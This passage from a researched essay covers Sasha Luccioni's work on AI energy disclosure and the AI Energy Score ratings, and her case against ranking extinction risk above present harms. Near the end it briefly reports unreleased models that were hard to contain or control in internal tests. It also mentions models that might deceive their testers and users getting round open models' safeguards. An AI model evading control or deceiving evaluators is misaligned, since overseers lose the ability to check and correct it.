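|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 June 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 21 August 2025 |
| Unit | "Average" ChatGPT query | 400-token answer | Median Gemini text prompt |
| Energy | 0.34 Wh | Not published | 0.24 Wh |
| Carbon | Not published | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 0.3 ml | 45 ml | 0.26 ml |
| Basis for electricity emissions | None given | Local grid | Net of clean-energy purchases |
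| Making the hardware | Not stated | Included | Carbon included, water not |

Mistral's answer appears to emit 38 times as much carbon as Google's. Calculating Google's emissions from its local grids reduces the ratio to about 12, and differences in answer length, model size and the treatment of manufacturing could account for much of the rest. Mistral's electricity use can't be worked out from its emissions figure. If the 1.14 grams came entirely from electricity, they would imply 20 watt-hours on the French grid but 3 on the average American one.

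For ordinary text, though, the published energy figures are fairly close to one another. Epoch AI had independently estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query, a tenth of the 3 watt-hours many people had quoted. A simple question in mid-2025 therefore probably took a few tenths of a watt-hour, and Luccioni's "we don't know" was too strong after that summer. It is still a fair description of what the companies reveal about images, video and long tasks.

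OpenAI has disclosed little more since. Its *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), last updated in June 2026, says that energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4 "aren't yet published". The page cites Epoch AI's estimate of ChatGPT's energy use rather than Altman's figure.

### How the AI Energy Score works

Luccioni had meanwhile proposed a test that didn't rely on companies to volunteer their own figures. She presented it on the TWIML AI Podcast in June 2024 as "Energy Star Ratings for AI Models", named after the US government label for efficient appliances. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025) lists Cohere, Meta, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University as partners. The finished version, the AI Energy Score, came out in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, it covered 166 models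 on 10 tasks.

The AI Energy Score method builds on the one in "Power Hungry Processing" and uses 1,000 examples for each task. The team runs every model on Nvidia H100 GPUs and counts only the GPU's energy towards the rating. It rates text generators in three classes, depending on whether they fit on a consumer GPU, need one data-centre GPU or need several. The most efficient models get five stars and the least efficient get one. The team plans to recalculate the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars as others improve.

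The project's own page, however, describes two different ways of awarding stars. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. The other gives five stars to the most efficient fifth of the models, four to the next fifth and so on. These rules can produce very different ratings, as an invented example with five models shows:

| Energy per 1,000 queries | Stars by equal bands of energy | Stars by equal fifths of models |
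|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Wh | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 Wh | 5 | 4 |
| 0.3 Wh | 5 | 3 |
| 1.0 Wh | 5 | 2 |
| 5.1 Wh | 1 | 1 |

The range here is 5.1 − 0.1 = 5 watt-hours, so each band is 1 watt-hour wide. The top band runs from 0.1 to 1.1 and contains four of the models. The AI Energy Score leaderboard follows this first rule. Of its 19 models for comparing the meaning of sentences, 15 have five stars, which would be impossible if only a fifth of the models could get five stars.

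The star ratings divide energy use into five equal bands, so the range of each band depends on the least efficient model. For extracting answers from a text, that model uses 178 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, and anything below about 36 gets five stars. A tiny version of BERT that uses 0.06 watt-hours gets the same rating as a general-purpose model that uses 34, about 600 times as much. Luccioni's main advice is to prefer the first kind of model to the second, but her own label doesn't show the difference here. Bands that each covered the same multiple of energy would show it better. The leaderboard also prints the watt-hours beside the stars, and careful buyers should use those figures.

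Comparing stars from different test dates can also mislead, because the team rated the December models separately. SmolLM-135M used 7.3 watt-hours and earned four stars in February 2025, while one of Google's small Gemma models used 9.3 and earned five in December. The stars also don't measure quality. The most efficient text generator on the list is a cut-down version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that few people would now want for serious work. The project tells users to consider accuracy and speed as well.

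Elsworth and colleagues object that the test, like the earlier study, sends queries one at a time, whereas a busy service runs them in batches. They found that two published methods of measuring the same Llama model gave results that differed sixfold. This is a good reason not to treat the leaderboard's watt-hours as the footprint of a commercial chatbot. The objection matters less for ranking models, provided batching benefits them about equally.

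### Reasoning models, and the models nobody can test

In December 2025 Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, then at Salesforce, added reasoning models to the project. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Fortune (2025) reported that they used 30 times as much energy on average as models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. Another version of the story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gives the figure as 100 times, but the project's own figure is 30.

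Reasoning can increase a single model's energy use by much more than the average. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, turning reasoning on raises a small Qwen model's use from 12 to 547 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, 46 times as much, and SmolLM3-3B's from 18 to 12,791, nearly 700 times as much. SmolLM3-3B belongs to the Hugging Face family that Luccioni had recommended for its efficiency. In her earlier study, the answers were so short that a model's size affected energy use more than the amount of text it generated. Here the amount of text matters more, so her advice to choose a small model should also include turning reasoning off when a question doesn't need it.

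The leaderboard doesn't include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which is its largest gap and the one she began with in 2023. Hugging Face lets developers of closed models run the test in a sealed software container and submit the logs, so they needn't hand over the model. But participation is voluntary, and a company that expects one star has no reason to apply. Appliance labels avoid this problem where the law makes them compulsory. Mistral AI suggested something similar for AI when it wrote that the impacts of training a model and of each use "could be mandatory figures to report".

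### Who should act

In 2024 Luccioni put the responsibility on the companies. She told Tech Won't Save Us that it was "unfair to tell people to stop using AI because of its climate impacts" and compared AI users to people in the countryside who have to drive because there is no bus. If Google puts generative AI into every search, people who need a search engine for work get it whether they want it or not. She also said that BP had invented the carbon footprint to shift blame onto individuals. BP popularised the idea in its advertising in the 2000s but didn't invent it. She wanted providers to show how much energy each search or chat used, or how much carbon it emitted, so that people could decide whether to use it.

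Eleven months later, on Pioneers of AI, she said that "we underestimate our power as consumers". She argued that it would make a big difference if everyone stopped using Google or ChatGPT, and that the belief that it was too late to choose suited the companies.

Luccioni's two positions are compatible as views about responsibility, since it can be unfair to blame one person for using a tool even if millions of people could change it by leaving. They are harder to reconcile as accounts of how much choice users have. People who were "boxed into" these systems in 2024 could apparently walk away from them in 2025, and she didn't say what had changed. She had allowed for some choice in 2024, though, when she recommended the search engine Ecosia, as she did again in 2025. A boycott is hard to organise, and users can't deliberately switch to the service that uses less energy if they don't know which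 one it is. Her appeal to consumers therefore still depends on her demand that providers publish energy figures.

Business customers have more bargaining power than either argument implies. A large customer can make disclosure a condition of purchase without waiting for a law or a boycott. The AI Energy Score project provides wording for customers to request a model's rating from suppliers or, failing that, its energy use and carbon footprint. It also offers contract terms under which a supplier that fails to disclose could face penalties. Luccioni's new firm, the Sustainable AI Group, advises business customers, which gives her a commercial interest in persuading companies that the footprint of their AI matters.

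## Her case against putting extinction risk first

From 2023, much of the news about AI's dangers concerned the possibility that it might wipe out humanity, and Luccioni argued that this fear drew attention away from AI's energy use. She had already favored focusing on AI's present uses before ChatGPT was released. In May 2022, she told Muller that AI taking over the world was "really far" off, and added that people had more influence over the outcome than they thought. They could opt out of sharing their data, or speak up if their local police used facial recognition. If they did, there would be "less chance that AGI is gonna take over the world". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual job a person can.) At that point she saw dealing with AI's present uses as a way to make the distant danger less likely, not as a competing concern.

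Her tone hardened in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a print comment to Motherboard, which the blog Birchtree quotes, Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection". She said it drew everyone's attention to hypothetical powers and proposed a vague remedy, when lawmakers could instead require transparency about training data or decide where companies may use these models.

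Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat preventing AI from wiping out humanity as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field (Goudarzi, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, who had supervised Luccioni at Mila, also signed.

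Luccioni gave her best-known reply that autumn in a TED talk, "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", which TED also released as a podcast. A transcript appears in GoTranscript's *AI Researcher Discusses Current Impacts and Future Directions for Sustainable AI* (2024). She began by describing an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. She had replied that existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's prospects) was "a distraction from its current, very tangible impacts". Her argument had changed a little since 2022, when she said the danger was far off. She now said only that nobody, including her, knew what would happen in 10 or 20 years.

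### Certain harms and speculative ones

Most of the talk was about harms that had already happened. Luccioni described how police wrongly accused Porcha Woodruff of carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, because a facial recognition system had misidentified her. She also discussed the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, and a tool she had built for exploring the images AI generators produce of about 150 professions. She found that lawyers and chief executives were shown as men almost every time.

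The climate figures in the talk are sound, but one of her examples isn't. She said that training BLOOM emitted as much carbon as driving a car five times around the planet. That distance is 200,000 kilometres, so BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes equals about 120 grams per kilometre, which is right for a fairly efficient car. She also said that a large language model emits 14 times as much carbon as a smaller one "for the same task, like telling that knock-knock joke". The closest match in her study compares two models at classifying text, and the smaller one, a version of BERT, can't tell jokes.

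We know Woodruff's arrest happened without needing a forecast, but knowing that a harm is real doesn't tell us its size. Luccioni herself complains that companies won't let anyone find out how large AI's emissions are. Climate change also doesn't fit neatly into her category of present harms. Carbon dioxide emitted today will warm the planet for centuries, and most of the damage will fall on people who aren't yet adults or aren't yet born. Climate scientists ask the public to act on projections for 2050 and 2100. Someone who accepts that can't dismiss a danger merely because it is 20 years away, but can argue that climate projections, unlike forecasts about AI, rest on well-tested physics.

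Bengio shares Luccioni's uncertainty but reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Taylor Owen, who interviewed him for the podcast *Machines Like Us*, Bengio asks why we wouldn't proceed with great caution if there is even a small chance of catastrophe. Bengio also thinks people exaggerate the split among scientists. He says he and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and was then at Meta, disagree about how soon the danger might come and whether industry can contain it, but agree that the danger is possible. He is also concerned about incentives, since even university labs mostly work on making AI more powerful.

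One objection to this argument is that it would justify caution about anything, however far-fetched. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) replies that the probability isn't tiny. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent. These are guesses by people with no record of predicting such things, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate, but it does show that the worry is common among people who build these systems. Not knowing what will happen in 20 years is also no reason to assume that it will be safe.

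Luccioni's better argument, which she made in 2022 and never entirely dropped, is that addressing AI's current problems could also reduce its future risks. In her TED talk, she said that tools for measuring AI's effects might make later models more trustworthy and "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". On the podcast The Creative Process, she said that more ethical and sustainable systems would make AI "less of a risk to society" for future generations.

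For some of what she wants, this is true. The computing time she asks companies to report is also what the European Union's AI Act uses to pick out potentially dangerous models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard approximation gives the total for BLOOM, which trained on about 366 billion tokens:

6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

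BLOOM is therefore about 26 times below the threshold, which anyone can check because the project published its figures. Other parts of her programme, such as an opt-out for artists or a test for bias in pictures of lawyers, are less useful here because they don't show whether a model would deceive the people testing it.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Calling extinction risk a "distraction" implies that people would pay more attention to present harms if they heard less about extinction. The Conversation argued in 2023, for example, that the open letter had drawn attention away from two Canadian letters, one by artists and one by civil liberties organisations, about people whom AI was already affecting. Those two letters did get less coverage, but they might have got little even without the open letter, because Elon Musk hadn't signed them.

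Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

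This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about so much. But people answering a survey can worry about everything at once, while ministers have limited time, research budgets have limited money and front pages have limited space. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of reading them for two years. Luccioni wants journalists to ask about energy and lawmakers to require companies to report it, and the experiments didn't test how either group divides its time.

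The rest of the evidence on that point is patchy. At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, a researcher who takes existential risk seriously, looked at legislation, web searches, funding and the social-media followings of AI's critics, and found no sign that interest in present harms had fallen. But ChatGPT could have raised interest in all AI topics, which would hide a modest crowding-out effect. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with both kinds of risk. It restricts police use of facial recognition, adds safety duties for the most powerful models, and requires developers of many general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, though only for regulators.

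Two international summits provide further evidence for Luccioni's claim. Britain's summit in November 2023 focused on the dangers of the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that it was a "missed opportunity" to discuss workers and communities. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave the environment a prominent place, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity because it had neglected safety. Each summit lasted only two days, so the time spent on one side's concerns left less for the other's.

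The presenters of the podcast *Science Vs* mentioned the extinction statement in *AI* (2023), an episode from the weeks after it came out, then turned to what they considered a more immediate threat, AI's ability to fool people. Luccioni used her part of the episode to talk about the workers whose feedback had made chatbots so fluent, and called their work "underpaid labor."

Some people who signed the extinction statement have also worked on climate change. Democracy Now! reported that the climate activist Bill McKibben had signed it. Bengio and Hassabis, who also signed, co-wrote *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* with Luccioni, who had described the paper to Muller. The signatories ask for extinction risk to be given a place "alongside" other risks, not ahead of them, although their statement doesn't name climate change.

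Luccioni told Tech Won't Save Us in July 2024 that for each person who talks about AI's actual costs, 50 others say that it is going to revolutionise whatever you do. Her account suggests that the people crowding out discussion of those costs are selling AI, and that hardly any of them are warning about extinction.

### AGI as an excuse

Her most specific complaint, made on the same podcast, was that the promise of AGI was mostly a distraction and a way to avoid regulation or scrutiny. The excuse is that if a company is about to build a machine that solves every problem, nobody would want to stop it or care what it costs. She used to hear this from corporate marketing people, and as a scientist she found it "really shocking" that she now heard it from researchers.

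Public statements by technology leaders support her argument. Altman said in January 2024 that AI's future would need an energy breakthrough, and he had invested heavily in a nuclear fusion company. Later that year Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Even if they are right about the benefits, that doesn't justify secrecy about AI's environmental footprint, just as an investor who expects an enormous return still wants to know the price.

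However, Luccioni conflates two ideas here. The promise that AGI will solve climate change can excuse high emissions, but the warning that AGI might kill everyone can't, because it is a reason to build less of it or to build it more slowly. If companies took Bengio's advice, they would probably use less electricity.

The two ideas share a history. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority), says in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists hyped AGI as a saviour, billionaires believed them, and companies started building what they hoped were its precursors. On this account, the people who warned about AGI had helped start the effort to build it. That is a fair criticism of the movement, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

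Fear of catastrophe has tended to lead to regulation rather than help companies avoid it. While Luccioni was recording the interview, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and other disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. Companies that wanted talk of catastrophe to protect them from lawmakers would have had little reason to oppose a bill that came out of such talk.

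Luccioni's employer, Hugging Face, also had an interest in this debate because its business is open models. Rules against catastrophic misuse could burden these models heavily, since nobody can recall an openly shared model once people have downloaded it and, as *Science Vs* explained, users can get round its safeguards more easily. There is no sign that this interest shaped her opinion, which she held when few people were discussing such rules.

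### Climate change and who survives it

Luccioni was angriest in the interview about how some people rank the risks. She said that the websites she had read put the existential risk of climate change close to zero because it wouldn't kill everybody, since people in rich countries could build barriers or bunkers. She called this "just such a privileged take that just really makes my skin crawl". She considers the climate crisis the greatest challenge the world currently faces, according to her introduction in AlgorithmWatch's *Community Building* (2023).

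She describes the ranking accurately. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values. These are his personal judgments, and the one for AI is very contentious.

The reasoning behind the ranking goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas killing everyone would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. The argument doesn't favour the rich, because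 they would die with everyone else.

Paris Marx, the host, then brought up William MacAskill, the best-known longtermist. As Marx described MacAskill's view, some farming would probably survive a rise of 15 degrees, and humanity would therefore be okay. The claim about agriculture is close to what MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he says that at 15 degrees the heat would still not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. The conclusion that the species would be okay is Marx's interpretation. MacAskill also writes that severe warming would be disastrous for hot, poor countries, and he calls decarbonisation a "proof of concept" for longtermism.

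Even so, the claim about crops is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a plant that survives may yield very little, and somebody has to harvest it. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that with 11 or 12 degrees of warming, most of the places where people now live would at times be too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. For comparison, the United Nations expects a little under 3 degrees this century on current policies.

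Luccioni's objection is strongest against using extinction as a cut-off. A ranking that counts only what ends humanity or permanently ruins its future gives almost no weight to a disaster that kills a billion people, most of whom would be poor, and leaves the rest to recover. A list ordered by existential risk leaves those deaths out, even though most longtermists would say they care about them.

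But the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't need future generations. It can be made by counting only people alive now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of AI causing extinction is 1 in 1,000:

0.001 × 8 billion people = 8 million expected deaths

The World Health Organization projects about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, counting undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. Luccioni's subject is AI's share of this. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) attributes about 0.5 per cent of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel to the electricity that data centres use, and AI accounts for only part of that. If the same share of the deaths belonged to data centres, the total would be:

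0.005 × 250,000 deaths a year × 20 years = 25,000 deaths

The second figure is crude, since it leaves out other causes of death and the rapid growth of data centres. Even if it is 100 times too low, the true figure is still smaller than the first. On these assumptions, extinction is the larger concern unless its probability is below about 3 in a million. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can estimate that probability. The size of a risk also isn't the only thing that matters when people choose what to work on. Luccioni knows how to measure and reduce a model's energy use, but it is much harder to know which work makes extinction less likely.

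### "Really far", four years on

By 2025 her interviews were mainly about energy ratings, disclosure and what users can do. AI had improved much faster than her answer to Muller implied. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (2026) tracks the length of tasks that models can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers.

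None of this amounts to AI taking over the world, and Luccioni had acknowledged that it depended on what the phrase meant. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), who expect rapid progress to continue, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. But "really far" has turned out to be a poor forecast of what the technology would soon be able to do.

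The companies' concerns have also become more concrete. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Such warnings can be good publicity, since dangerous products sound powerful, but a delay costs a company money in a race with its rivals.

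A model that its makers struggle to control in a test is a current, measurable problem. Luccioni's demand that companies measure what their systems do and publish the results applies to those tests as much as to electricity use.
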